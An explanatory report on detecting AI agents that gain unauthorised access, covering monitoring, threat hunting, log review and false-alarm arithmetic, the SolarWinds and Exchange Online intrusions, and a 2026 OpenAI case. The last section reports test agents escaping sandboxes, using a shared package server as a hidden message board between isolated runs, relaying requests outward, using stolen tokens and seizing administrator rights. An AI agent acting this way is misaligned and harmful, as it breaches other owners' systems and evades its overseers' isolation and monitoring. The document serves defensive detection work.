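# Continuous monitoring and threat hunting for AI agents that gain access to unauthorised systems

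## How monitoring, threat hunting and log review work

Intrusion detection is the practice of noticing unauthorised use of a computer system. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the field to a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. For most of the time since then, the intruder was a person or a program that a person had written. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) reached real computer systems that they had no permission to use. Live monitoring caught some of these episodes within days, victims or outside researchers caught others,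 and some were discovered only months later in stored records.

Security teams detect AI agents' access to unauthorised systems in three main ways. In continuous monitoring, software examines records on an ongoing basis and raises alerts while the activity is still under way. In threat hunting, analysts start from a hypothesis and search for intrusions that triggered no alert. Retrospective log review means going through stored records after the event to find or reconstruct what happened. All three depend on telemetry, the records that systems produce of activity such as network traffic, logins, commands and tool calls.

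"Continuous monitoring" also has a wider, official meaning in the United States. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) defines it as "ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" in support of decisions about risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, issued this guideline as SP 800-137. According to a footnote, "continuous" means often enough to support those decisions, and data collection always happens at discrete intervals, however short. According to the guideline, an organisation also cannot monitor efficiently with only manual or only automated processes.

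Much of this official monitoring checks whether the controls in the security plan are in place and still work. TaoSecurity's *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (2009), a blog post about an earlier NIST guideline, argues that such checks leave out the part that would make a difference, which is watching for adversaries. The 2011 guideline partly answers this criticism by asking organisations to maintain an understanding of threats and threat activity. But an operator's sandbox can still pass every scheduled check while an agent inside it is reading somebody else's files. NIST's glossary has a second definition under *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* that is closer to what agents require. It describes automated procedures that ensure nobody circumvents the controls, or that track the actions of subjects suspected of misuse.

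### What "unauthorised" means for an agent with a valid key

Unauthorised access is use of a system, account or data without the permission of its owner, even where the password or key is valid.

An agent repairing a failing test in a company's code repository might find a cloud access key that a contractor left there years ago. It might then use the key to open a storage area that belongs to the contractor's other client. This access would be unauthorised because the storage owner never agreed to it. It would involve no failed login or software flaw, because the storage service would be working as intended when it accepted the key.

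An agent needs permission from a system's owner to access it. Whoever gives the agent its task can grant access only to their own systems, so even a legitimate task does not authorise access to anyone else's. This also applies in security tests. If an agent is told to break into a practice target but the address it reaches belongs to a real company outside the test, its instructions do not authorise that access.

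Security teams already classify harm done through valid access as an insider threat. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, extends this category to agents that work inside an organisation. Its definition covers an insider who does damage "intentionally or unintentionally", so an analyst can classify an incident without first determining what the agent was trying to do. The login record can look the same whether the agent read its instructions too broadly, compounded small errors across a hundred steps, or fell to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or document and the model treats it as an instruction.

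A log may not show that an agent was involved. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common standards for managing logins, such as OAuth 2.0, assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed machine identity. If an agent works under an employee's account and starts several sub-agents, the log may record them all under one name.

Anderson's 1980 report dealt with a similar problem, the "masquerader" who uses somebody else's account. Axelsson quotes the signs Anderson proposed to look for in audit records: use outside normal hours, abnormal frequency of use, abnormal volume of data, and abnormal patterns of reference to programs or data. The first three are less useful for agents, because an agent has no working hours and its frequency and volume of use vary widely between legitimate tasks. The pattern of programs and data it accesses is probably the best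 sign of the four, provided the analyst knows what the task was.

### Four layers of records

The outermost layer is the network. A flow record contains the two addresses, the time, the port and the number of bytes. Records from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns site names into numeric addresses, add the names that a machine looked up. Many agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from other systems, and the traffic that leaves it is called egress. Egress records are useful because a sandbox should produce so few kinds of them. In the example of the stray key, they would include a lookup of the storage provider's name, a connection, and perhaps 300 megabytes coming back. They would not show which customer's storage it was, because encryption hides the content and one provider serves many customers. If hundreds of sandboxes share one gateway, records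 made outside that gateway do not identify the agent either. A DNS lookup alone proves only that a machine asked for an address, not that it connected.

Identity and cloud control logs record which identity signed in, with which key and from where, and what it then did in the cloud account, such as creating a machine, changing a permission or reading a stored secret. This layer links each action to a named resource. For the stray key, the logs would show a successful sign-in under the contractor's name, but not who was really using the key. Cloud providers generally log administrative actions by default, but customers often have to turn on and pay for logs of individual file reads. After an intrusion, the owner may therefore know that someone had access to a store of documents but be unable to establish which ones they opened.

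Host sensors are programs that record which processes start on a machine, which commands they run, which files they open and which connections they make. These records show which program made each connection, which a network log does not. But a sensor covers only the machine it runs on. Sandboxes often exist for only minutes, and the sensor's records are deleted with the sandbox unless they are sent elsewhere. Agents are also hard to monitor this way because their ordinary work resembles an intruder's. A coding agent lists directories, downloads packages, and writes and runs scripts, and many detection rules for hosts treat these actions as suspicious.

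The innermost layer, the trajectory, exists only for agents. It is the ordered record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results over a whole session. The reasoning text, which the model writes before and between its actions, is called its chain of thought. The harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools and memory, is the natural place to collect the trajectory because, as Frontier Model Forum points out, the agent's actions pass through it. Only the trajectory shows the task, the stated reason and the action together. An analyst could read in it whether the agent took the key it found for a project credential, or noted that the key belonged to someone else and used it anyway.

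Trajectories also have gaps. If a tool call starts a program, the trajectory records the command and any output returned, but not everything the program did afterwards. The chain of thought is text the model generated, and it may not be a full or accurate account of what led to the action. OpenAI, which monitors both reasoning and actions, has had to deal with this problem. Long jobs with many sub-agents spread the record across many files. Frontier Model Forum expects monitoring strategies built around human-initiated actions to fall short for such jobs, and lists monitoring that respects users' privacy as an unsolved problem.

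Usually no single party holds all four layers. The agent's operator has the trajectory, the sandbox's host records and the egress log. The victim has the account's sign-in log and the host records of the machine the agent reached. Each side can see only part of the event, and matching their records requires a common reference, such as a key identifier or a source address, and clocks that agree. A time zone error of one hour can make a run that wasn't involved appear responsible.

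### From a record to an alert

A collector copies records from the machines to a central store and puts them into a common format. A detector then tests each record or group of records. If the test is positive, the system opens an alert, and an analyst decides whether it is real. The last step is escalation, which means passing the alert to people who have the authority to stop the activity, because the alert itself does not stop the agent.

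The simplest test is a fixed rule. Axelsson calls this policy detection. Somebody decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable and writes a rule that permits or denies by default. For a sandbox with a short list of approved destinations, the rule can be that any connection to an address not on the list raises an alert. Such an alert is easy to understand because the rule itself is the explanation. However, rules cover only what their writers thought of. In the example, if the storage provider is on the approved list because the company also uses it, the rule raises no alert. A more general rule catches more variants but also more innocent activity, and Axelsson warns against including any element with even a remote chance of firing on benign behaviour.

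Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a measured baseline of normal behaviour, so it doesn't need a list of bad behaviour. Suppose an operator measures each agent run's downloads for a month and finds an average of 20 megabytes per run, with a standard deviation of 5. It sets the threshold four standard deviations above the average, at 40 megabytes. The run that pulled 300 megabytes from the contractor's storage raises an alert, even though nobody had anticipated a stray key. So does a run that legitimately installed a large software library. If agents were already misusing credentials during the month of measurement, the baseline includes that misuse. The normal range also shifts suddenly with a new model version or a new kind of task.

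Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why security teams rarely used machine learning for anomaly detection despite extensive research. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas anomaly detection requires it to recognise something new after training on examples of only one kind. Errors also do far more harm than in product recommendation, where a bad suggestion is harmless. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that it is hard to define "normal", and there is little good public data for testing detectors. They also described a semantic gap, in which the detector flags activity as unusual but the analyst needs to know what it means. They advised narrowing the target and studying the particular setting rather than giving up. They wrote about networks, but their argument about variety seems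 to apply even more strongly to agents, which are sold on their ability to take on tasks they have not been given before.

A tripwire is a decoy file, credential or service that no legitimate user touches, so any use of it can raise an alert without the operator having to define normal behaviour. For instance, the operator can create a cloud key that opens nothing, record its identifier, leave it where an agent exploring beyond its task would find it, and set an alert for any attempt to sign in with it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of controls, otherwise calls for organisations to reduce the information that outsiders can discover about their systems, but makes an exception for decoys of this sort. For agents, a decoy key gives a clearer warning than a decoy file, because a thorough coding agent may open every file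 in a repository for good reasons but is much less likely to have a good reason to sign in with a stray key. A tripwire raises no alert if the agent never encounters it, and an operator can place tripwires only in its own systems or where another owner agrees to them.

### Why most alerts can be false

Recall and precision measure how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are real cases. A detector can have excellent recall but very low precision because the cases it looks for are rare.

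Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 agent runs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 involves unauthorised access. That makes 100 bad runs and 999,900 ordinary ones. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the ordinary runs by mistake. It catches 95 of the 100 bad runs. It also flags 9,999 ordinary ones. Of 10,094 alerts, 95 are real, a precision of 0.9%. In general, with *b* for the share of bad runs, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

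precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Better recall hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 bad runs would reach a precision of 1.0%. The false-alarm rate is what matters, as the same example shows with recall fixed at 95% and ten minutes of an analyst's time for each alert:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,682 |
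| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 182 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% | 32 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90.5% | 17 |

The false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.01% before half of the alerts are real. At a rate of 1%, the operator would need about 210 people working eight-hour shifts to read the alerts.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves about ten records. One record in 50,000 is therefore part of an intrusion. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and about 58% are real if it catches 70% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% of alarms are real, even if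 it catches them all. Axelsson doubted that even policy detection, which people often consider the most resistant to false alarms, could reach 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of intrusions.

He admits that his probabilities were assumptions. His belief that the security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if precision were poor is also an assumption, but the arithmetic holds for whatever figures an operator puts in. For agents, those figures are mostly unknown, although the cloud data company Snowflake has measured precision on real agent sessions.

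The false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts actions or runs. If a detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of single actions, but a run consists of 200 actions, about 2% of ordinary runs will contain at least one false alarm, which puts the operator back among the worst cases in the table.

A second detector can filter out many of the false alarms. If it has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and examines only the 10,094 alerts from the first, about 86 real cases and 100 false ones remain, a precision of 46%, but nine or ten more real cases are missed. These figures hold only if the two detectors err independently, which is optimistic, because an unusual but legitimate job tends to look unusual to every detector. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for studying false alarms as closely as real detections. This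 is tedious, but a single misbehaving script can cause hundreds of alerts, and fixing it removes them all. NIST says that the volume of data may overwhelm a security team unless it uses automated analysis, including machine learning. It adds that people must keep watch as well, since a capable adversary may be able to retrain the system to classify malicious activity as harmless.

Monitoring teams also have to decide what to do with an alert that is probably false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a journal article, observes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which govern when to respond. Waiting for more evidence is often sensible with a human user, but an agent can do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, so it can do more damage during the same wait. Pausing an agent is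 also less disruptive than locking an employee out, at least while few alerts come in. At 10,094 alerts a day, pausing every flagged run would interrupt almost ten thousand legitimate jobs daily.

### How a hunt runs

Some intrusions raise no alert, whatever the threshold, and threat hunting is meant to find them. NIST made it a separate control, RA-10, which was new in the fifth revision of SP 800-53, according to Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting*. The control requires an organisation to maintain a capability to search its systems for indicators of compromise and to detect, track and disrupt "threats that evade existing controls". The organisation must use this capability at a frequency it sets for itself. Indicators of compromise are traces such as unusual network traffic, unusual file changes or malicious code. NIST describes hunting as an active measure, in contrast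 to firewalls, intrusion detection systems and the software that collects and correlates security events.

Practitioners disagree about what counts as threat hunting. Carnegie Mellon University's *Threat Hunting* (2023), a set of training slides, quotes a definition in which hunters assume that a compromise has already happened and that other tools have missed it. The slides also report that some people exclude answering alerts, responding to incidents, and scanning for a list of indicators that someone else supplied. NIST's definition would include such a scan. *On The Hunt* (Basilio, 2024) would include it too, since it describes the usual practice as searching old data ad hoc for a list of indicators, then watching for them in new data. The stricter definition is more useful for agents, because a list of known malicious addresses is little help when an agent connects from an address that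 its own operator owns.

A hunt for the stray key might go like this, with invented figures:

1. The hypothesis. Some agents have signed in to services with keys that the operator did not issue to them.
2. The data. Thirty days of sign-in attempts as the harness recorded them, together with the operator's list of which keys it gave to which run.
3. The query. All successful sign-ins where the key is not on the list for that run. It returns 212 rows.
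4. The finding. Of these, 190 come from a service key that the harness itself uses, and 20 from a project whose keys had changed names. The analysts read the trajectories of the remaining two runs. In one an engineer had supplied a key by hand. In the other the agent had found the contractor's key.
5. The new rule. Any sign-in with a key that is not on the run's list now raises an alert, with an exception for the service key.

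The last step turns a search that took analysts days into a test that runs continuously. The 211 false positives are as useful for writing that test as the one true positive, because without them the new rule would have immediately flooded the alert queue. A hunt that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It may mean that there was nothing to find, that the hypothesis was wrong, or that the data lacked the relevant field. Missing fields are worth adding at once.

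Another reason to choose hypotheses with care is that a published list of attack techniques can omit relevant ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RA-10 Threat Hunting* maps the control to eight techniques from a standard catalogue, all of which involve exploiting software flaws or compromising a supplier. None covers the simple use of a valid account. A team that based its hunting programme on this table would look for break-ins and might never check for an agent that gained access with a working key.

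### Going back through stored records

Hunting often uses stored data, so it overlaps with retrospective review. The usual difference is that a review begins with something already known, such as a complaint from outside, a newly discovered flaw or an incident at another company. One control in SP 800-53, RA-5(8), covers reviewing historic audit logs to find out whether anyone had exploited a newly discovered vulnerability before it was found. According to NIST, such a review can establish, among other things, the extent and duration of an intrusion, the methods used, and the information the intruder took or altered.

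Monitoring, threat hunting and log review all depend on what the operator decided beforehand to log. If the operator stored tool calls but not their results, a reviewer can tell that the agent requested a file but not whether it received one. Operators with very large numbers of runs may store only a sample of trajectories. If they store one run in ten, a single bad run has a 10% chance of being stored. If the same behaviour occurred in 20 runs, the chance that at least one is stored is 88%. Reviewing samples is therefore reasonably good for finding repeated behaviour but poor for finding single events.

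The second is how long to keep it. Suppose a company keeps sign-in logs for 90 days and learns of an intrusion that began 120 days ago. The logs from the first 30 days of the intrusion are gone. The company can easily mistake the oldest surviving trace for the start of the intrusion, and may then tell customers that the intruder had access for 90 days. Logs from different layers also expire at different times. A team may have a complete trajectory in which an agent uses a key, while the storage owner has already deleted the log that would confirm what the key opened.

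The third is whether the records can still be trusted and searched. An intruder with control of a machine may be able to alter its logs, so copies in a separate store are more reliable. Formats change, identifiers get reused, and unindexed text is slow to search.

Log review has the same base-rate problem as live monitoring, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces the same proportion of false hits on old runs as on new ones. Unlike a live monitor, a reviewer can see the whole session, including how it ended, and has time to run slow and expensive tests on it. The reviewer can also look for problems that nobody knew to look for when the run took place, but cannot stop anything that has already finished.

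### Five dates for every incident

Incidents are hard to compare if one company measures time from the first alert and another from the day of its press release. Recording the same five dates for each incident makes them comparable.

The start is the first unauthorised action. The first signal is the first alert, complaint or other warning to reach a person or an alert queue at the time. A log entry found to be revealing only months later does not count, because the first signal would then nearly always coincide with the start. Recognition is when someone responsible understands that unauthorised access has occurred. Containment is when a person or an automatic control ends the access. Notification is when the party responsible tells those affected.

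The dates need not come in this order. An automatic block can contain an intrusion weeks before anyone recognises it. Sometimes the activity stops only because the agent's task has ended, which is not containment. If the victim notices first and has to tell the operator, the victim and the operator will have different dates of recognition, and both are worth recording.

Dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection, is the figure most people quote, but it is ambiguous because "detection" can mean either the first alert or the point at which someone recognises the intrusion. For example, suppose an agent first uses the contractor's key on 3 March. An alert fires on 4 March and sits in a queue until 20 May, when an analyst opens it, understands it and cancels the key. The operator informs the owner of the storage on 2 June and publishes an account on 30 July. The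 dwell time is one day if counted to the alert, and 78 days if counted to the analyst's recognition of the intrusion. Recording a single detection date would hide the fact that the detector worked and the delay occurred in the queue.

The five dates do not include the date of disclosure, 30 July, which is the date most often mistaken for the date of discovery. News reports usually give it in the first line, and many company statements give no other date. In this example, a reader who took it for the date of discovery would arrive at 149 days, nearly twice the true figure, and would blame the monitoring for ten weeks in which the operator already knew. Readers can just as easily underestimate how long the agent had been inside, because a company that says "We disclosed within days" may be counting only from recognition.

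## Two intrusions by human attackers: SolarWinds and Exchange Online

US government investigators have documented two large espionage campaigns in which the attackers' access looked legitimate. In 2020, thousands of organisations installed a SolarWinds software update that Russian intelligence had tampered with. In 2023, a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Both times, a customer found the intrusion by investigating an alert that could easily have been harmless.

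### SolarWinds, 2020

Orion, the SolarWinds product involved, monitors networks and manages the devices on them. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, dates the break-in at SolarWinds itself to as early as January 2019. The intruder began adding malicious code to Orion in February 2020, and SolarWinds unknowingly offered the affected updates for download from late March to early June. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received one, and that the intruder went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

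Many of these networks had extensive monitoring, yet nobody reported the campaign until December 2020, when FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, did so. Witnesses explained why at a hearing on 23 February 2021, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022). The malicious code came inside a genuine update from a trusted supplier, and installing updates promptly is standard security advice. The code lay dormant at first, then sent traffic that resembled Orion's own. It also disabled security products on the machine. A list of known malicious addresses would not have helped either, because when FireEye asked Microsoft and the intelligence agencies about the addresses used against it, none of them had seen those addresses before.

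Once inside, the intruder stole credentials and signed in as employees. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the senators that this was especially hard to notice during the pandemic, with everyone working from home. The range of logins that anomaly detection had to treat as normal had just become much wider.

Blocking outgoing traffic from Orion servers might have stopped the intrusion at some sites. Senator Ron Wyden reported that the Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the malicious code could not contact its controllers. SolarWinds' chief executive confirmed that Orion did not need the internet to do its regular work. Mandia was sceptical of firewalls because his company ran over 600 simulated attacks a year and no firewall had ever stopped one. But Wyden's argument is stronger for a machine with a narrow job, such as many agents'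 sandboxes, because almost any outside connection is suspicious there. Blocking outgoing traffic would have done little against an intruder who was already signing in as an employee.

FireEye's own discovery began in late November 2020 with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), given to two House committees, explains that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, Mandia called this one a "severity-zero alert", which in context seems to mean the lowest grade. The alert showed only that the registration had occurred, and no log showed whether it was authorised. FireEye learned that it was not by asking the employee, who had not registered a new phone.

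The company then worked backwards from that one account. Roughly 100 investigators followed every lead until the earliest remaining trace of the intruder pointed to a SolarWinds server. They took the software apart, went through 18,000 files and over a million lines of low-level code, and found the implant. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it was "the last place you'd look". FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published indicators for other organisations the next day. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) places his visit to the National Security Agency just before Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November. FireEye therefore took at least 17 days after learning of the intruder to find out how it had entered.

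Few victims could have done the same. FireEye investigates breaches professionally, had responded to over 1,000 that year, and already had sensors recording detailed evidence. Mandia said the other victims did not know they had been compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

Those organisations could search their stored records for the published indicators, but GAO found that federal agencies had preserved data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence they could collect. A search for the Orion implant would also have missed victims the intruder had reached by other means. Senator Mark Warner cited a press report that these made up as many as 30% of all victims.

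### Exchange Online, 2023

When somebody signs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a digitally signed pass that the user's software presents with each later request. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to sign its own tokens. The group reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts.

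The State Department's security team noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, one of the team's own detection rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to the contents of mailboxes. The team had used this log to list every application that opened mailboxes, and had measured how each one normally behaved. The rule applied anomaly detection to a narrow target, much as Sommer and Paxson had recommended.

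The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged could have been normal. The team rated the event moderate but contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday 19 June, they had confirmed that an intruder had accessed six accounts. Threat hunters from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were already working in State's network on a routine engagement, but it was the alert that exposed the intrusion.

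The intruder got into six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the intrusion had been discovered. Microsoft had at first assumed this was an ordinary case of stolen passwords or a compromised device. It invalidated the key on 24 June and realised two days later that the intruder had been forging tokens.

State could write its rule because it paid for a premium licence that included the MailItemsAccessed log. Few, if any, of the other victims had this licence. CISA later reproduced the intruder's method of copying email and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided creating entries in this log, so every victim that had the log would have had the evidence. But having the log was not enough to detect the intrusion, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in any detail.

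The missing log hampered the later reviews as much as it had hampered detection. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim and turned on the premium logging, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft could not hand over earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. Microsoft's first reports dated the access at Commerce to 21 June, but other audit logs it provided later moved the date back to 6 June. British victims also lacked the enhanced logging, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

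Microsoft had better evidence for its own search, because no legitimate system was signing tokens with the stolen key once it was invalid. Any use of the key was therefore the intruder's, and searching for it gave almost no false positives. This helped Microsoft to establish which accounts the group had targeted, but not how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about that and assigned a team to each. In September 2023 it published a post saying that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It then found that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. The start date of the campaign is also uncertain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May, but the board heard that it may have been earlier, because Microsoft's estimate relied on logs that it normally kept for 30 days.

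The board recommended that cloud providers supply a minimum standard of audit logging by default and without extra charge.

The five dates show how differently the same methods worked for three victims:

| | FireEye, 2020 | State Department, 2023 | Commerce Department, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unknown, after late March | 13 June (earliest access State reported to the FBI) | 6 June |
| First signal | Late November | 15 June | 23 June |
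| Recognition | Before 26 November | 19 June | 23 June |
| Containment | No date in Mandia's statement | 24 June | 24 June |
| Notification | FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December | State told Microsoft on 16 June | Microsoft told Commerce on 23 June |

The State Department had its first signal after two days and the Commerce Department after 17. Without the later audit logs, Commerce would have appeared as quick as State.

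### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the most recent industry figures. Across the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outside organisations informed them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom. In 2024, the shares for victims and outside organisations were both 43%. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also found the first evidence itself in July 2026, in an intrusion by AI agents.

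Mandiant, which Mandia founded in 2004 and which is now part of Google Cloud, sells incident response. Its figures cover its own investigations of targeted attacks, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has found and those that victims dealt with alone. These omissions bias the median in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. The sample also changes from year to year. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the longer dwell time to attackers becoming better at evading defences. But the share of espionage groups among those Mandiant observed rose from 8% to 16%, and a different mix of cases could raise the median even if no kind of intruder had become harder to find.

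Dwell times also varied widely around the overall median. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions with one piece of espionage malware lasted 393 days on average. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so victims of such long intrusions can no longer establish how the intruder first got in. It advises keeping logs for longer. Mandiant has a commercial interest in customers taking this problem seriously, but the figures support its advice, and Commerce had a similar experience on a smaller scale.

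### What should carry over to agents

Investigations of intrusions by AI agents will probably depend on existing logs just as much. A company whose systems an agent has entered is in much the same position as Commerce was, because another party holds the best records and decides when to share them. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it had confirmed more details, and gave Commerce only part of the data the department requested. The operator of a misbehaving agent could be just as cautious about sharing its records.

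FireEye and State also found their intruders through weak alerts that a busy team might have closed. They could check these alerts because there weren't thousands of them. An operator with very many agent runs can't investigate each one by hand, so it needs an automatic version of FireEye's question to the employee, such as checking whether the operator issued this key for this run. The agent's own answer would be weaker evidence than such a check.

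The assumption that an intruder works at human speed is less likely to hold for an AI agent. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* quotes Mandia as saying that the intruder was active for three hours one day, then returned a week later for a couple more. At two or three hours a week, a month's activity comes to about 10 hours, which an agent that never paused would complete in less than half a day, even if it worked no faster than a person. The State Department's four days from first anomaly to confirmation were quick for an espionage case but would be slow against such an agent. Human speed was already a doubtful assumption for organised crime. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and a second group gaining access fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often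 installs the second group's tools during the initial infection.

Investigators in both cases could also assume that a single operator was pursuing a purpose. State Department analysts quickly saw that the targeted officials were preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which helped them narrow their search. A hundred agents on different tasks may reach accounts that have nothing in common, and an analyst might treat each intrusion as isolated. But copies of one model may well repeat the same steps, in which case a pattern found in one run is worth searching for in all the others.

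Anderson's warning sign, use outside normal hours, does not apply to agents, and location is little better. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in. An agent does not need to do this, because its legitimate work already comes from its operator's machines.

AI agents may be easier to detect than these intruders. Mandia thought the SolarWinds intruder cared more about staying hidden than about completing its mission, and such care partly explains the long dwell times for espionage. An agent that exceeds its permissions during a task may not try to hide, so 122 days is probably a poor estimate of how long an agent would go undetected. The North Korean workers are a closer comparison in one respect, because they also do their damage through accounts they were given.

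## OpenAI's research environment, May to July 2026: alerts that did not stop the agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had already received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later and did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest account of these weeks and dates most events to the minute.

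### One server between the agents and the internet

OpenAI trains and tests models in a research environment that gives each run its own container, a closed-off workspace with a shell and other tools. Many runs had no direct internet access but still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages. Some runs could also read web content through a second service, WebCache, which applied central rules.

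This arrangement made monitoring difficult. Connections from a container to Artifactory were normal, and so were connections from Artifactory to the outside, so an agent that got the server to fetch something for it would leave two ordinary-looking network records. Many runs also shared one Artifactory credential, so a sign-in record could not show which agent had signed in. OpenAI lists poor attribution of network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address, but the shared credential made attribution harder.

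ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the case, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turned off its usual safety filters for the test to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

### Late May: a team sees agents on the internet

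The first known file that agents wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the server gradually became a message board between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Also on 13 May, an agent gained unauthorised access by using somebody else's Hugging Face access token, which was exposed on the internet, to search for the same file.

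On 26 May at 18:24 UTC, an agent first made Artifactory relay a request to an outside address, an attack known as server-side request forgery. That evening, agents in an unrelated run used other people's tokens to write to Hugging Face through WebCache. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access. The company does not give an exact date for this observation or explain what the team did next.

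The team had a confirmed example and a server with a narrow purpose, which was enough to start a threat hunt. A package server such as Artifactory normally contacts a limited set of package sites, so analysts could have listed every other address it had contacted and every stored file that was not a package. The shared credential would have made it slower to link each result to a run, but the list would have shown whether the observation was a one-off.

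Because these were training runs, leaving the behaviour alone not only gave the agents more time but could also make the behaviour part of the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for completing its task, and whatever it did to earn the reward becomes more likely. OpenAI later found that probing of infrastructure outside the task had increased during one training run that contributed to the internal model. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed.

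### 27 June: the alert and the decision not to stop

Agents in an ExploitGym run took over Artifactory on 26 June. At 20:15 UTC they exploited a flaw that let them gain administrator rights with the ordinary shared credential, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts.

The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to see which services respond. OpenAI does not give the time of the alert, but it came at most a little over a day after the takeover. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a pivot for reaching other machines. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

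One possible explanation for this advice is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep there is much weaker evidence of trouble than one in an accounts department. Staff who see many such alerts from cyber tests may reasonably learn to close them, as Axelsson feared security officers in general would. OpenAI does not say how many alerts its staff were handling, so the detector's precision is unknown.

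However, the responders already knew that the alert was real, that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating, and that the agents were using a shared server to reach other machines. A test of hacking ability permits agents to attack their assigned target, and neither Artifactory nor the network around it was that target. Pausing one internal evaluation would also have caused little disruption compared with pausing thousands of customers' jobs.

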